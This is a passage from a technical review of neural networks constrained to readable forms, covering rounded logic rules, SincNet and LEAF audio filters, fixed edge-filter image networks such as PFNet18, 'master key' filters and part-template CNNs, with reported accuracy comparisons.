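The rounded rule may not perform as well as the network did in training. Suppose an "and" condition has a weight of 0.6 and its letter is missing. The combination outputs 0.4 during training and 0 after rounding, and many such differences can change the answer. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026) tests a network designed to become a discrete machine. With the two safeguards against this problem removed, 17 of 97 training attempts produced a smooth version that got at least 99% of the symbols right on sequences of length 40 and a discrete version that did not. *Task-Aware Discretization of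 Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2026) adds that rounding can also improve a network, and that a network that loses nothing in rounding may still not be the best discrete one. CR2N's test results already include any loss from rounding, but Collery and colleagues don't report the smooth network's accuracy, so the size of that loss is unknown.

The evidence on stability is indirect, because neither they nor Jiang and Bosch trained the same network once with rounding and once with penalties. Kusters and colleagues argue that the sigmoid trains more robustly than the usual form of rounding, but they don't test this. Both rounding and penalties depend heavily on their schedules and can wipe out everything a network has learned, as CR2N's empty rules and Leandro's constant networks show. Neither looks clearly more stable. Failures are easier to spot with rounding, because the printed rule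 is visibly empty, whereas the gaming detector's filters can fail because of leftover weights too small to notice.

### Comparisons with unconstrained networks

Kusters and colleagues compared their rules for tabular data with another paper's results for an ordinary neural network, so the comparison isn't closely matched. The rules were 1 point less accurate on two datasets, 3 points less accurate on a third and 1 point more accurate on the fourth. They used only two to five "and" combinations on three of the datasets and six on the remaining one.

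*Hamming Encoder* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) reports a better-matched test on eleven sequence datasets. Its filters set the largest weight at each step to 1 and the others to 0, so each filter represents one short string. The network uses the usual form of rounding and leaves the final layer unrestricted. It averaged 80.3%, compared with 78.8% for an ordinary convolutional network with the same settings. The lead depends on one dataset of 424 sequences in seven classes, where the constrained network scored 63.3% and the ordinary one 44.6%. Without that dataset, the ordinary network is ahead by 0.2 points. Dong and colleagues think the constraint helps on small datasets by limiting what the filters can learn, and the results fit that explanation. On the largest binary dataset, which has 4,302 sequences, the constrained network scored 7 points lower than the ordinary one.

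They also tested CR2N on eleven datasets, with much worse results. The local model averaged 54.4% and the global model 52.2%, while a decision tree built from sequence patterns reached 77.1%. Seven of the datasets have more than two classes, which CR2N can handle only by combining several two-class models. This can't fully explain the results, because the global model sometimes found no rule at all on two of the four binary datasets. On the dataset of 4,302 sequences, however, the local model reached 97.1% with an average of 1.6 patterns, the best result of any method in that comparison. CR2N works very well when the data contain a short rule that fits its template, but it has few other ways to classify sequences when there is no such rule.

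More recent work reports results for the network and its rules separately. *Differentiable Rule Induction from Raw Sequence Inputs* (2026) does so on 13 time-series datasets. One rule, which matches a fall between steps 15 and 25 followed by a rise between steps 30 and 40, has a precision of 0.83 and a recall of 0.89. *Bern2Edge* (2026) extracts rules after training and loses 1.87 points of accuracy with its largest network. *Compact Rule-Based Classifier Learning via Gradient Descent* (2025) lets the designer cap the number of rules and conditions in advance, which would prevent anything like the 3,900 conditions for the peptides. Collery's doctoral work, summarised in UCLouvain's *Expressive classification rule learning with an emphasis on learning from sequential data* (2024), instead adds functions that aggregate values, so that a single condition can express more.

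## Audio filters restricted to a band-pass formula

A 0/1 filter suits data made of separate symbols or yes-or-no features. A sound recording is a long list of air-pressure readings, often 16,000 per second, and a single reading means nothing by itself. Engineers describe sounds by their frequencies, so a readable audio filter needs weights that pick out a range of frequencies. *Speaker Recognition from Raw Waveform with SincNet* (Ravanelli and Bengio, 2018) builds this template into the first layer of SincNet, a network that identifies people by their voices. Each filter in that layer is a band-pass filter, which passes only the frequencies between two cut-offs, and training adjusts only those cut-offs.

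### From two cut-offs to 251 weights

The formula starts from an ideal low-pass filter, which passes all frequencies up to a cut-off f and blocks everything above it. Plotted against frequency, its response is a rectangle from −f to f. The inverse Fourier transform converts this response into weights. At sample n, counted from the middle of the filter, the weight is

∫ e^(2πixn) dx = sin(2πfn) / (πn) = 2f · sinc(2πfn),

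where the integral runs from −f to f, sinc(x) means sin(x)/x, and frequencies are in cycles per sample. Subtracting a low-pass filter with cut-off f₁ from one with a higher cut-off f₂ leaves only the band between them:

g(n) = 2f₂ sinc(2πf₂n) − 2f₁ sinc(2πf₁n)

For a band from 300 to 500 Hz at 16,000 samples per second, f₁ is 0.01875 and f₂ is 0.03125. The middle weight is 0.025, and the weight 20 samples away is −0.0225. The weights swing from positive to negative and back about every 40 samples, which is the period of a tone at 400 Hz, the middle of the band.

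The formula gives weights that extend infinitely in both directions, but each SincNet filter has only 251 weights. Cutting the formula off abruptly would make the filter pass some frequencies in its band more strongly than others and let through some frequencies outside the band. Ravanelli and Bengio therefore multiply the weights by a Hamming window, a curve that falls smoothly from 1 in the middle to 0.08 at the ends. They found no significant difference with other common windows.

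Even with a window, a short filter can't have sharp edges. By the usual rule for the Hamming window, each edge of a 251-sample filter is about 200 Hz wide at this sampling rate. A filter with cut-offs at 490 and 510 Hz would pass a band roughly 100 Hz wide. The learned cut-offs can therefore make a narrow filter look more selective than it is.

An ordinary filter of this length has 251 free weights, while a SincNet filter learns only its two cut-offs. The first layer has 80 filters, so SincNet learns 160 numbers there instead of 20,080. Because the formula is smooth, gradient descent can adjust the cut-offs directly, and each adjustment changes all the filter's weights together. This hard constraint needs no penalty or schedule, unlike the constraint on the gaming detector's binary filters.

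### Identifying speakers from a few seconds of speech

Ravanelli and Bengio tested SincNet on two collections of read speech. For TIMIT, they used five sentences from each of 462 speakers for training and three for testing. For LibriSpeech, they used 12 to 15 seconds of speech from each of 2,484 speakers for training and sentences of 2 to 6 seconds for testing. The network classifies 200-millisecond pieces, then averages its outputs over the sentence. The unconstrained baseline has the same architecture but ordinary filters in the first layer. Another network takes its input from a fixed mel filterbank, a set of band-pass filters spaced to imitate human pitch perception, with more filters at low frequencies.

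| First stage | Sentences misclassified, TIMIT | Sentences misclassified, LibriSpeech |
|---|---|---|
| SincNet filters | 0.85% | 0.96% |
| Ordinary filters | 1.65% | 1.00% |
| Fixed mel filterbank | 0.86% | 1.55% |

The template improved accuracy on both datasets, but the gap is large only on TIMIT. TIMIT has 1,386 test sentences, of which SincNet got about 12 wrong and the ordinary network about 23. Those are few mistakes to base a conclusion on, although the error rate on individual pieces of TIMIT speech also fell, from 37.7% to 33.0%. On LibriSpeech, SincNet's main advantage was faster training, which took 1,200 epochs instead of 1,800. Ravanelli and Bengio chose the architecture's settings on TIMIT and don't mention tuning the ordinary network separately, which may have favoured SincNet.

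The template probably improves results because it suits the signal and the training data are scarce. Voices differ in how their energy is spread across frequencies, so band-pass filters are a sensible first step. An ordinary network must learn 251 weights for each filter from a few seconds of speech per person, and it can fit accidental details of the recordings. Ravanelli and Bengio found that some of its filters had noisy responses or passed several unrelated bands. The results for the fixed filterbank fit this explanation. On TIMIT, it did as well as SincNet, so the gain there came from using band-pass filters, not from learning which frequencies they should pass. On the larger LibriSpeech collection, both kinds of learned filter did better than the fixed ones.

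The advantage doesn't extend to all kinds of sound. *LEAF* (Zeghidour, Teboul and colleagues, 2021) compared SincNet with a network whose filters start as band-pass filters but can then take any shape. SincNet was more accurate at identifying speakers from the VoxCeleb collection (43.5% against 25.3%) but less accurate at recognising the pitch of musical notes (83.8% against 91.3%). Their average accuracies over eight tasks were almost the same, at 73.1% and 72.9%. The two systems also process the filters' output differently, so these gaps can't be attributed to the template alone.

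### What the cut-offs show about a voice

To see which frequencies SincNet relied on, Ravanelli and Bengio added up the frequency responses of all the filters trained on LibriSpeech. The total had three clear peaks. The first covered the range of voice pitch, which averages 133 Hz for men and 234 Hz for women. The second was near 500 Hz, the average first formant of English vowels. Formants are resonances of the throat and mouth that vary with the vowel and the speaker. The third peak, from 900 to 1,400 Hz, covered some second formants. The ordinary network's filters also favoured low frequencies, but their total had no clear peaks at the formants.

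Ravanelli and Bengio conclude that SincNet adapted its filters to the task. However, the filters started at mel-scale cut-offs, which are already concentrated at lower frequencies. They compare SincNet with the ordinary network, but comparing the total response of SincNet's filters before and after training would have shown how much of the pattern came from the data.

The cut-offs describe only the first layer. The network then has two ordinary convolutional layers and three fully connected layers of 2,048 units each, with more than 8 million unrestricted weights in total. The 160 cut-offs make up less than 0.002% of the network's parameters. All the sound passes through the filters they define, but a reader can't tell from the cut-offs why the network chose one speaker over another.

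A much smaller network has the same limitation. *SincDPNet* (Chowdhury, Samui and Saha, 2026) puts 25 sinc filters in front of a classifier for bathroom sounds, meant for monitoring older people without cameras. The filters' cut-offs make up 50 of the network's 2,848 parameters. The network labelled 68% of door sounds as a walker or crutch. Both kinds of sound are short knocks with energy at many frequencies, but a walker or crutch usually knocks repeatedly. A list of frequency bands can't show how the network handles repetition, because that happens in the unrestricted layers.

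### Filters that stay where they start

A more basic objection is that training may hardly change the filters. Much of the evidence concerns LEAF, the audio front end that Zeghidour and colleagues developed as a replacement for the mel filterbank. It uses Gabor filters, which multiply a wave by a bell curve:

φ(t) = e^(2πiηt) · e^(−t²/2σ²) / (√(2π)σ)

Training adjusts each filter's centre frequency η and width σ, so a filter has two free numbers instead of 401. The filters start on the mel scale. Zeghidour and colleagues found that the filters stayed close to it, and took this as a sign that the mel scale is a strong starting point. There were some differences at both ends of the range. For example, the lowest filter ended near 60 Hz, compared with 100 Hz in the mel filterbank.

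*Learnable Frontends that do not Learn* (Anderson, Kinnunen and Harte, 2023) tested that explanation by starting LEAF's filters in four arrangements: evenly spaced, on the mel scale, on the similar Bark scale, and at random. The two tasks were detecting speech in noise and identifying 397 bird species. Birds sing at much higher frequencies than people speak, so filters that adapt to the data should settle at different frequencies for the two tasks.

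To measure movement, they treated each filter's frequency response as a probability distribution and calculated the Jensen–Shannon distance between the response before training, P, and after it, Q:

D = √[½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)], with M = (P + Q)/2

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. With base-2 logarithms, D is 0 for identical responses and 1 for responses that don't overlap. If only a filter's centre moves, not its width, a distance of 0.07 is a shift of about a sixth of the bell curve's standard deviation, and 0.51 is about 1.3 standard deviations. The table gives the average distance over 40 filters, with scores for filters frozen at their starting values and for trained ones. F1 combines precision and recall.

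| Starting arrangement | Distance moved, speech | F1 on speech, frozen and trained | Distance moved, birds | Accuracy on birds, frozen and trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced | 0.07 | 0.841, 0.862 | 0.43 | 71.6%, 73.4% |
| Mel | 0.13 | 0.826, 0.858 | 0.22 | 71.4%, 71.8% |
| Bark | 0.10 | 0.834, 0.860 | 0.30 | 70.8%, 71.6% |
| Random | 0.23 | 0.802, 0.807 | 0.51 | 68.1%, 71.5% |

Training the filters improved all eight of these scores, so the small movements helped. But the filters did not converge on a common arrangement. On speech, the random filters moved most and still finished well behind the others. On birds, the mel filters moved least, even though the evenly spaced ones did better both before and after training. Since the mel filters stayed near a worse starting point, a good starting point can't be the full explanation for why filters move so little. Anderson and colleagues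 attribute this to the optimisation, which seems to settle on the nearest acceptable solution.

Larger training steps don't solve the problem. In *EfficientLEAF*, Schlüter and Gutenbrunner (2022) raised the filters' learning rate, which let some of their parameters settle at new values but reduced accuracy. Another possible cause is that later layers compensate for badly placed filters, so moving the filters would do little to reduce the network's error. This would fit a finding in *Learning neural audio features without supervision* (2022) that networks trained on labelled sounds did only somewhat worse when SincNet's or LEAF's filters started at random instead of on the mel scale.

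Most of LEAF's advantage over a mel filterbank seems to come from its trainable volume adjustment rather than its learned filters. Averaged over the eight tasks, LEAF scored 76.9% and the mel filterbank scored 73.9%. When Zeghidour and colleagues replaced the mel filterbank's logarithm with a trainable volume adjustment like LEAF's, its score rose to 76.4% with the filters still fixed. *What is Learnt by the LEArnable Front-end (LEAF)?* (Meng, Sethu and Ambikairajah, 2024) compared LEAF before and after training on keywords, emotions and languages, and found that only the volume adjustment had changed noticeably. Training the whole front end instead of leaving it at its starting values barely changed accuracy, which rose from 94.8% to 95.2% on keywords and fell from 91.7% to 91.0% on languages.

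If filters stay at their initial values, they reflect the designer's choices and reveal very little about the data. The weights are still faithful, because the network does use those bands, but the bands are not a discovery about speech or birdsong. Only the difference between the initial and final filters can be evidence of what training found, such as LEAF's move towards 60 Hz or the randomly placed bird filters' drift towards even spacing. Nobody has shown that SincNet's three peaks came from training rather than from the filters' initial values.

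Designers can respond by not learning the filters at all. *xEEGNet* (2025), a network that detects dementia from EEG (electrical recordings of the brain), starts with seven predesigned filters, one for each standard band of brain waves. In *Should Audio Front-ends be Adaptive?*, Zhang, Wickramasinghe and colleagues (2025) instead let a small controller network adjust the widths of Gabor filters while the system runs. They report better accuracy than existing learnable front ends, but because each filter's width depends on the incoming sound, people can no longer read a single band from it.

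### Newer tests on household sounds and brain signals

Sinc layers are still used for speech. *DeepGESI* (2025) uses one alongside a conventional spectrogram to predict how well people with hearing loss will understand a recording. *Acoustic neural networks* (2025) uses five sinc filters to recognise spoken digits, partly because a band-pass filter can be built as a physical acoustic device.

Chowdhury and colleagues measured the template's effect more directly. They changed only the first layer of their bathroom-sound network and tested each version in a bathroom that was not in the training data. The score is macro-F1, the average F1 over the seven kinds of sound.

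| First layer | Macro-F1, mean and standard deviation of three runs |
|---|---|
| Sinc filters with learned cut-offs | 0.651 ± 0.049 |
| Sinc filters with fixed cut-offs | 0.644 ± 0.046 |
| Ordinary trainable filters | 0.615 ± 0.051 |

The sinc filters again did better than the ordinary ones, but the difference of 0.036 is smaller than the variation between runs. Learning the cut-offs added only 0.007. As on TIMIT, most of any benefit seems to come from the band-pass shape itself.

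*Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (Jeon, Cho and Suh, 2026) reports a much larger gain on brain signals, with an unexpected explanation. While developing an EEG network, the researchers replaced an ordinary convolutional first layer with 64 sinc filters. They then trained a simple classifier on the network's features to tell which of two movements a person was imagining. Its score rose from 0.538 to 0.715, where guessing gives about 0.5. These figures come from a project log because the original outputs were not kept.

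The filters were meant to cover 2 to 100 Hz, which includes the 8 to 30 Hz rhythms that change when people imagine moving. But the program divided by the sampling rate twice, once for the cut-offs and once for the time steps, so all 64 filters passed only slow signals, with upper limits between 0.24 and 0.73 Hz. The 8 to 30 Hz range held 14% of the power in the original signal but 0.58% in the filters' output. The intended band selection therefore did not cause the rise in the score.

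Because of a scaling error, the filters in this network did not pass the bands specified by their learned cut-offs, so anyone who read the cut-offs would have reported the wrong bands. This is a weakness of templates computed from a formula. The two cut-offs describe the filter only if the program converts them into weights correctly, and good accuracy doesn't prove that it does. Jeon and colleagues checked by feeding pure tones through the filters. One designed for 10 to 13 Hz amplified a 0.3 Hz tone about 169 times and reduced a 10 Hz tone to 7% of its strength. With the scaling corrected, the same filter amplified the 10 Hz tone about 28 times and almost eliminated the 0.3 Hz tone.

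## Image networks built from edge filters and part templates

In the audio networks, fixed band-pass filters often did nearly as well as filters with learned cut-offs. Image researchers have gone further and fixed every spatial filter in a network. In *Convolutional Neural Networks Do Work with Pre-defined Filters*, Linse, Barth and Martinetz (2024) rebuilt ResNet18, a standard image-recognition network, around 16 small edge and line detectors. In the resulting model, PFNet18, training changes only how the network combines the detectors' outputs.

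### One fixed filter per channel

Each layer of ResNet18 works on channels, which are grids of numbers measuring how strongly some pattern appears at each place in the image. An ordinary layer learns a separate 3 × 3 filter for every pair of input and output channels. A layer with 256 input and 256 output channels therefore has 65,536 filters and 589,824 weights.

PFNet18 replaces such a layer with a module that works in four steps:

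1. The module gives each input channel one filter from the pool of 16, in a fixed rotation, so channels 1, 17 and 33 all get the first filter.
2. It slides the filter over the channel, which produces one filtered channel for each input channel.
3. It rescales the results and sets every negative value to zero, an operation called a ReLU.
4. At each position, it calculates every output channel as a weighted sum of the filtered channels.

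If h(c) is the fixed filter for channel c and w(o, c) is a learned weight, output channel o is, leaving out the rescaling,

y(o) = Σ w(o, c) · ReLU(h(c) ∗ x(c)),

summed over all input channels c, where ∗ means sliding the filter over the channel. The first module is an exception. It applies all 16 filters to each of the image's three colour channels, which gives 48 filtered channels.

Half of the filters detect edges and half detect thin lines, in horizontal, vertical and diagonal directions. One edge filter has 0.17 in each cell of its top row, zeros in the middle row and −0.17 in each cell of the bottom row, so it gives a high score where a bright area lies above a dark one. The entries of every filter sum to zero, so an area of uniform brightness scores zero.

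A module with 256 channels on each side learns 65,536 weights, one ninth as many as the ordinary layer. The whole network has 1.46 million parameters, or 13% of ResNet18's 11.23 million. The share is slightly more than one ninth mainly because PFNet18 keeps ResNet18's final classification layer and the weights on some of its skip connections at full size. Skip connections carry a layer's input past the next few layers. The 16 filters contain 144 numbers.

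### A problem that two weights can solve

Linse (2025) extended this work in a doctoral thesis, *Towards Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks Through Visualization and Systematic Simplification*. The thesis includes a toy problem in which a module of this kind is completely readable. Each image contains short horizontal and vertical dashes, and the task is to say which are more numerous. The module uses two fixed filters. H has 2s in its middle row and −1s everywhere else, and V is the same filter turned on its side. The network adds up the positive responses to H over the whole image and subtracts the positive responses to V:

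f(x) = Σ [ReLU(H ∗ x) − ReLU(V ∗ x)]

A positive total means more horizontal dashes. The only learned weights are the +1 and −1 that combine the two filters, and this rule classifies all 1,024 images correctly. An ordinary network would need at least two layers and 36 parameters.

A horizontal dash five pixels long, with brightness 1 on a background of 0, produces positive responses to H that add up to 30. The ends of the dash produce positive responses to V that add up to 6. The dash therefore adds 24 to the total, and a vertical dash subtracts 24. If the dashes are far enough apart, the output is 24 times the difference between the two counts. Without the ReLU, the positive and negative responses to each filter would cancel, and the total would always be zero.

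### Accuracy with 16 filters

Linse and colleagues trained both networks from scratch on six datasets. The table gives the average test accuracy over five runs.

| Dataset | Training images | PFNet18 | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 (mixed objects) | 2,020 | 65.6% | 57.2% |
| Flowers102 | 2,040 | 80.7% | 73.4% |
| CUB-200-2011 (birds) | 5,994 | 53.0% | 58.5% |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 6,667 | 75.5% | 73.3% |
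| Stanford Cars | 8,144 | 77.1% | 77.9% |
| CIFAR10 (small images) | 50,000 | 92.2% | 94.3% |

PFNet18 does better on three datasets and worse on three. Its biggest leads are on the two smallest datasets. This is consistent with the results for the audio and sequence networks, where templates helped most when training data were scarce. Dataset size doesn't explain all of the differences, though, because PFNet18 trails by 5.5 points on birds and leads by 2.2 on aircraft, even though the two datasets have a similar number of images.

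PFNet18's lead on flowers also depends on blurring, which is separate from the choice of filters. At three points in ResNet18, a skip connection halves the resolution by keeping every second pixel in each direction, so a thin line can disappear. PFNet18 blurs the channels slightly before these steps. Without the blur, its accuracy on flowers is 72.4%, one point below ResNet18. Adding the same blur to ResNet18 raises its accuracy only to 74.4%. Linse and colleagues explain that an ordinary layer filters each channel many times and so has many chances to preserve the line, while PFNet18 filters it once.

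PFNet18 is smaller than ResNet18 and needs about one seventh as many multiplications, but it was slower, taking 37 milliseconds to process a batch of images that ResNet18 processed in 27. Graphics processors are efficient at a few large operations, and PFNet18's modules split the work into many small ones.

### Random filters as a control

A network with fixed filters might do well whatever the filters contain, because the learned combinations can make up for a poor choice. Linse and colleagues note that Gavrikov and Keuper had already built successful image classifiers from fixed random filters, so Linse's group trained PFNet18 on flower images with 16 random filters in place of the edge and line detectors. Accuracy fell from 80.7% to 74.0%, still slightly above ResNet18's.

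The template's content therefore adds nearly seven points of accuracy on this dataset, but a network can match ResNet18 without a meaningful template. When the researchers let each module adjust its own copy of the random filters, accuracy rose only to 74.5%, compared with 80.1% when the modules started from the edge and line detectors and could adjust those. Gradient descent did not make the random filters as useful as the adjusted detectors, much as randomly placed audio filters did not end up in the best arrangement.

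The thesis repeats the control on four datasets with a larger version of the module. In this version, each channel passes through all nine filters in the pool, which gives the network as many trainable parameters as ResNet18. The comparison therefore no longer mixes the effect of the template with the effect of a smaller network.

| Filters | Flowers | Birds | Aircraft | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
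| ResNet18, all filters learned | 73.4% | 58.5% | 73.3% | 77.9% |
| Nine edge and line filters | 84.3% | 61.3% | 79.7% | 82.6% |
| Nine random filters | 78.8% | 60.3% | 74.6% | 79.8% |
| Nine edge and line filters, no ReLU after them | 78.3% | 50.0% | 71.3% | 72.6% |

On average, the edge and line filters beat ResNet18 by 6.2 points and the random filters beat it by 2.6, so about 40% of the gain doesn't depend on what the filters detect. On aircraft, accuracy also varied more between runs with random filters, with a standard deviation of 3.7 points compared with 0.2 for the edge and line filters.

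The ResNet18 baseline may be slightly too weak. Its figures are identical to those in the earlier comparison, although Linse gives a different batch size and learning rate for the new experiments. If Linse reused the old results, the new settings may have favoured the fixed filters.

Without the ReLU (last row), the module can combine the nine fixed filters into many other 3 × 3 filters. The entries of each fixed filter add up to zero, and so do those of any weighted sum of them. The module therefore can't learn a filter that responds to uniform brightness, as an ordinary layer can, although Linse describes this version as able to learn every possible filter. It scores below ResNet18 on three of the four datasets. With the ReLU, the module discards negative responses before it combines the rest, but a filter and its reverse together preserve both the positive and negative responses. This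 explains why adding nine more filters, mostly reversed copies of the first nine, raised accuracy by another one to two points. *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs* (2024) also pairs filters this way, in networks with ten frozen filters made up of five patterns and their opposites.

The advantage disappears with much more training data. On ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories, the network with nine filters reached 67.6% accuracy and ResNet18 reached 69.6%. A version with 18 filters reached 70.2%, but it has twice as many parameters as ResNet18.

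Fixed filters can also greatly reduce accuracy in networks without skip connections. VGG13, an older network of this kind, scored 74.8% on flowers with ordinary filters and 40.2% with the fixed ones. Removing the skip connections from PFNet18 had a similar effect. Linse suspects that skip connections help by passing channels on unchanged, which the modules can't easily do themselves because none of the fixed filters simply copies a pixel.

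### Eight filters that trained networks approach

People chose the filters in PFNet18, but other researchers have studied which filters networks learn when none are prescribed. They study depthwise-separable networks, which, like PFNet18's module, apply one filter per channel and then take a weighted sum, but learn both the filters and the weights. In *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis*, Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues proposed that the filters in such networks tend towards the same general-purpose set, whatever the dataset, task or architecture.

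Researchers tested whether filters from deep layers are more specialised than those from early ones by dividing ImageNet into man-made and natural objects. They trained a ConvNeXt Tiny network on the man-made objects, copied its filters into a new network, and froze them while training the rest of that network on the natural objects. The new network reached 86.9% accuracy, the same as a network that had learned its own filters. Shuffling the frozen filters between layers reduced accuracy to 86.2%. Using only the filters from the first three layers, repeated through the rest of the network, gave 86.9% again. Deep filters therefore seem to be no more specialised than early ones.

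Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues (2025) then looked for the smallest sufficient set in *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs*. They trained a network to compress each 7 × 7 filter into a single number and to rebuild the filter from it. Fifty evenly spaced numbers gave 50 candidate filters. They replaced every filter y in a trained network with the closest match of the form a·f + b, where f is one of the candidates. If f has a mean of zero and a length of one, the best values are

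a = Σ fᵢyᵢ and b = the mean of y.

They removed the candidates one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal reduced accuracy least. Accuracy stayed fairly stable until about ten were left. After a second search among close variants of the best ten, they kept eight.

Four of the eight filters compare a pixel with its immediate neighbour above, below, left or right, so they detect very fine edges. Two detect broader vertical and horizontal edges and resemble derivatives of a Gaussian (bell curve). One sharpens the image, with a weight of 0.98 in the centre and slightly negative weights around it. The last blurs the image slightly, with a weight of 0.92 in the centre and about 0.15 in the four adjacent cells.

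The table compares networks that learned all their filters with networks limited to these eight. For the fourth column, the researchers replaced a trained network's filters with the eight and did no further training. For the last, they froze the eight filters and trained the rest of the network. The figures in brackets are for ordinary networks that had an extra stage of pretraining.

| Network | Learned filters | ImageNet accuracy, learned filters | Eight filters swapped in | Trained with eight frozen filters |
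|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2 Pico | 2,944 | 79.7% (80.3%) | 73.1% | 80.2% |
| ConvNeXt V2 Tiny | 6,624 | 82.5% (82.9%) | 76.7% | 82.7% |
| ConvNeXt V2 Large | 27,072 | 84.5% (85.8%) | 81.2% | 85.4% |
| HorNet Tiny | 11,488 | 82.3% | 76.0% | 81.8% |

The filters came from ConvNeXt but also worked well in HorNet, which has a different design, and this supports the idea that they are general. On small datasets, the frozen filters again did better than learned ones. With frozen filters, a small ConvNeXt improved from 66.0% to 77.7% on flowers and from 36.3% to 66.4% on cat and dog breeds, but it lost 0.6 points on the larger CIFAR10.

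As a control, Babaiee and colleagues swapped eight random filters into the trained ConvNeXt networks, and accuracy fell to about 0.1%, which is chance level. They take this as evidence that networks converge on the eight patterns. The drop shows that a trained network depends on the form of its filters, but not that random filters would fail in a network trained with them from the start, as Linse's networks were.

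Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari (2025), in *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters*, replaced the eight learned filters with ones computed from formulas, using differences between neighbouring pixels and a discrete version of the Gaussian. Each filter then depends on only one or two widths. Swapping the best set into a trained ConvNeXt V2 Tiny reduced its accuracy by about 17 points, to 65.7%. When the rest of the network was trained with these filters in place, accuracy reached 82.5%, compared with 82.7% for the original eight and 82.8% for learned filters, averaged over three runs each.

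This is also the better estimate of how much the template reduces accuracy, at 0.1 points for the original eight filters and 0.25 for the formulas. However, the constrained networks benefited from earlier training. Lindeberg and colleagues looked at a fully trained network to decide which formula-based filter each channel should get, and they started the other weights at pretrained values. Without a trained network to copy, someone building a constrained one would need another way to assign the filters.

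The assignments also show that the networks rely little on edge detection. Of the 6,624 filters in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, 4,176 are closest to the blur and 915 to the sharpening filter, both of which mostly preserve the value at the centre. Only 23% match one of the six edge detectors. The networks do learn simple filters that people can name, but these differ from PFNet18's set, which has no blur and discards uniform areas. This fits Linse's suspicion that the fixed edge and line filters depend on skip connections to carry the rest of the image forward.

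### Known filters, unknown combinations

Linse argues that fixed filters make networks more transparent. After the ReLU, each filtered channel contains only the positive responses to a filter that people chose, and training can only combine these responses. This makes each step easier to read, because someone inspecting any module can say exactly which comparison of neighbouring values it makes.

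The filters' outputs can be harder to interpret in later modules. In the first module, a horizontal edge filter finds places where a colour is brighter above than below. In the tenth, the same kind of filter receives a mixture of hundreds of earlier responses and finds places where that mixture is stronger above than below. Knowing that the filter detects an edge explains little if nobody knows what the mixture represents.

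In the part of PFNet18 with 64 channels, each module output combines 64 filtered channels, and each of these comes from an output of the previous module, which combines another 64. After three modules, a single output depends on 64³, or 262,144, routes through the filters, and the ReLUs block different routes for each image. The largest modules also have 262,144 learned weights each. The objection to the real-valued filter for student actions applies here on a much larger scale.

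The 144 fixed numbers account for about 0.01% of PFNet18 by the parameter-counting definition of explanatory potential. The filters are also a small share of ConvNeXt's weights. In a layer with 768 channels, the 7 × 7 filters have 37,632 weights. The two steps that mix the channels expand them to 3,072 and then reduce them to 768, and each step has 2,359,296 weights. Freezing the filters may reduce accuracy so little because most of what the network learns is in other weights. Lindeberg and colleagues warn that their interpretation of the eight filters applies to the whole population of filters, not to individual ones, because each filter works on a different channel.

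Linse and colleagues had to use a post-hoc method, activation maximisation, to find out what PFNet18 had learned. The method starts with random noise and repeatedly changes the image to make a chosen unit respond more strongly. For the category "motorbike", PFNet18 produced a shape with two wheels and a saddle, while ResNet18 produced mostly textures. The researchers, who chose the pictures by hand, took them as a sign that PFNet18 relies more on shape than ResNet18 does. The pictures can suggest what a unit responds to, but they came from optimising an image rather than from reading the weights.

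### Templates for what a filter detects

In *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017) wanted each filter in a network's last convolutional layers to respond to one part of one kind of object, such as a cat's head. To do this, they applied templates to each filter's output and left its weights unrestricted.

The output is an n × n grid that shows how strongly the filter responds at each place in the image. For every cell μ of the grid, there is a positive template that describes the ideal output when the part is there:

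T(i, j) = τ · max(1 − β · d/n, −1)

Here d is the number of horizontal and vertical steps from cell (i, j) to μ, β is 4, and τ is a small positive constant. On a 14 × 14 grid, the template has these values:

| Steps from μ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value, as a multiple of τ | 1 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.14 | −0.14 | −0.43 | −0.71 | −1 |

The positive values form a diamond of 25 cells. There is also one negative template, with −τ in every cell, for images that don't contain the filter's object. A 14 × 14 grid therefore has 197 templates.

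When the network processes an image, it finds the filter's strongest response, multiplies the output by the template centred there, and sets negative results to zero. This removes every response outside the diamond. During training, an added loss encourages the filter's original output to match one of the templates. The fit between an output x and a template T is the sum of their products, Σ x(i, j)·T(i, j). If a filter responds with 10 in a single cell, the fit with the template centred there is 10τ. If it responds with 5 in each of two cells that are seven or more steps apart, the fit with the template centred on either one is 5τ − 5τ = 0.

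The loss for a filter is the negative of the mutual information between its outputs X and the templates:

Loss = −Σ p(T) Σ p(x|T) · log[p(x|T) / p(x)],

where the outer sum runs over templates, the inner sum runs over outputs, and p(x|T) is proportional to e raised to the power of the fit. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is high here when a filter's output leaves little doubt about which template it matches. Zhang and colleagues show that lowering the loss reduces two kinds of uncertainty: whether the image contains the filter's object, and where the part is. The first discourages a filter from responding to several kinds of object, and the second discourages it from responding in several places.

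Training uses no part labels. The program assigns each filter to the category whose images activate it most, and the filter learns to detect a part during training. People choose the form of the filter's output in advance, but they have to look at the results to find out which part it detects. Many of the filters detected heads.

Zhang and colleagues measured interpretability by checking how well the area where each filter responded most strongly overlapped with parts that people had outlined. A filter's score is the share of images in which this area overlaps enough with the filter's best-matching part. The table shows the results for six kinds of animal in the Pascal VOC Part dataset. The accuracy columns cover both recognising one kind of animal and choosing among all six.

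| Network | Part score, one animal | Accuracy, one animal | Accuracy, six animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ordinary | 0.348 | 95.4% | not given |
| AlexNet, with templates | 0.654 | 93.9% | not given |
| VGG-M, ordinary | 0.357 | 96.8% | 81.9% |
| VGG-M, with templates | 0.708 | 94.2% | 88.0% |
| VGG-S, ordinary | 0.257 | 97.7% | 78.2% |
| VGG-S, with templates | 0.390 | 95.5% | 86.1% |
| VGG-16, ordinary | 0.495 | 98.7% | 89.7% |
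| VGG-16, with templates | 0.770 | 95.4% | 91.6% |

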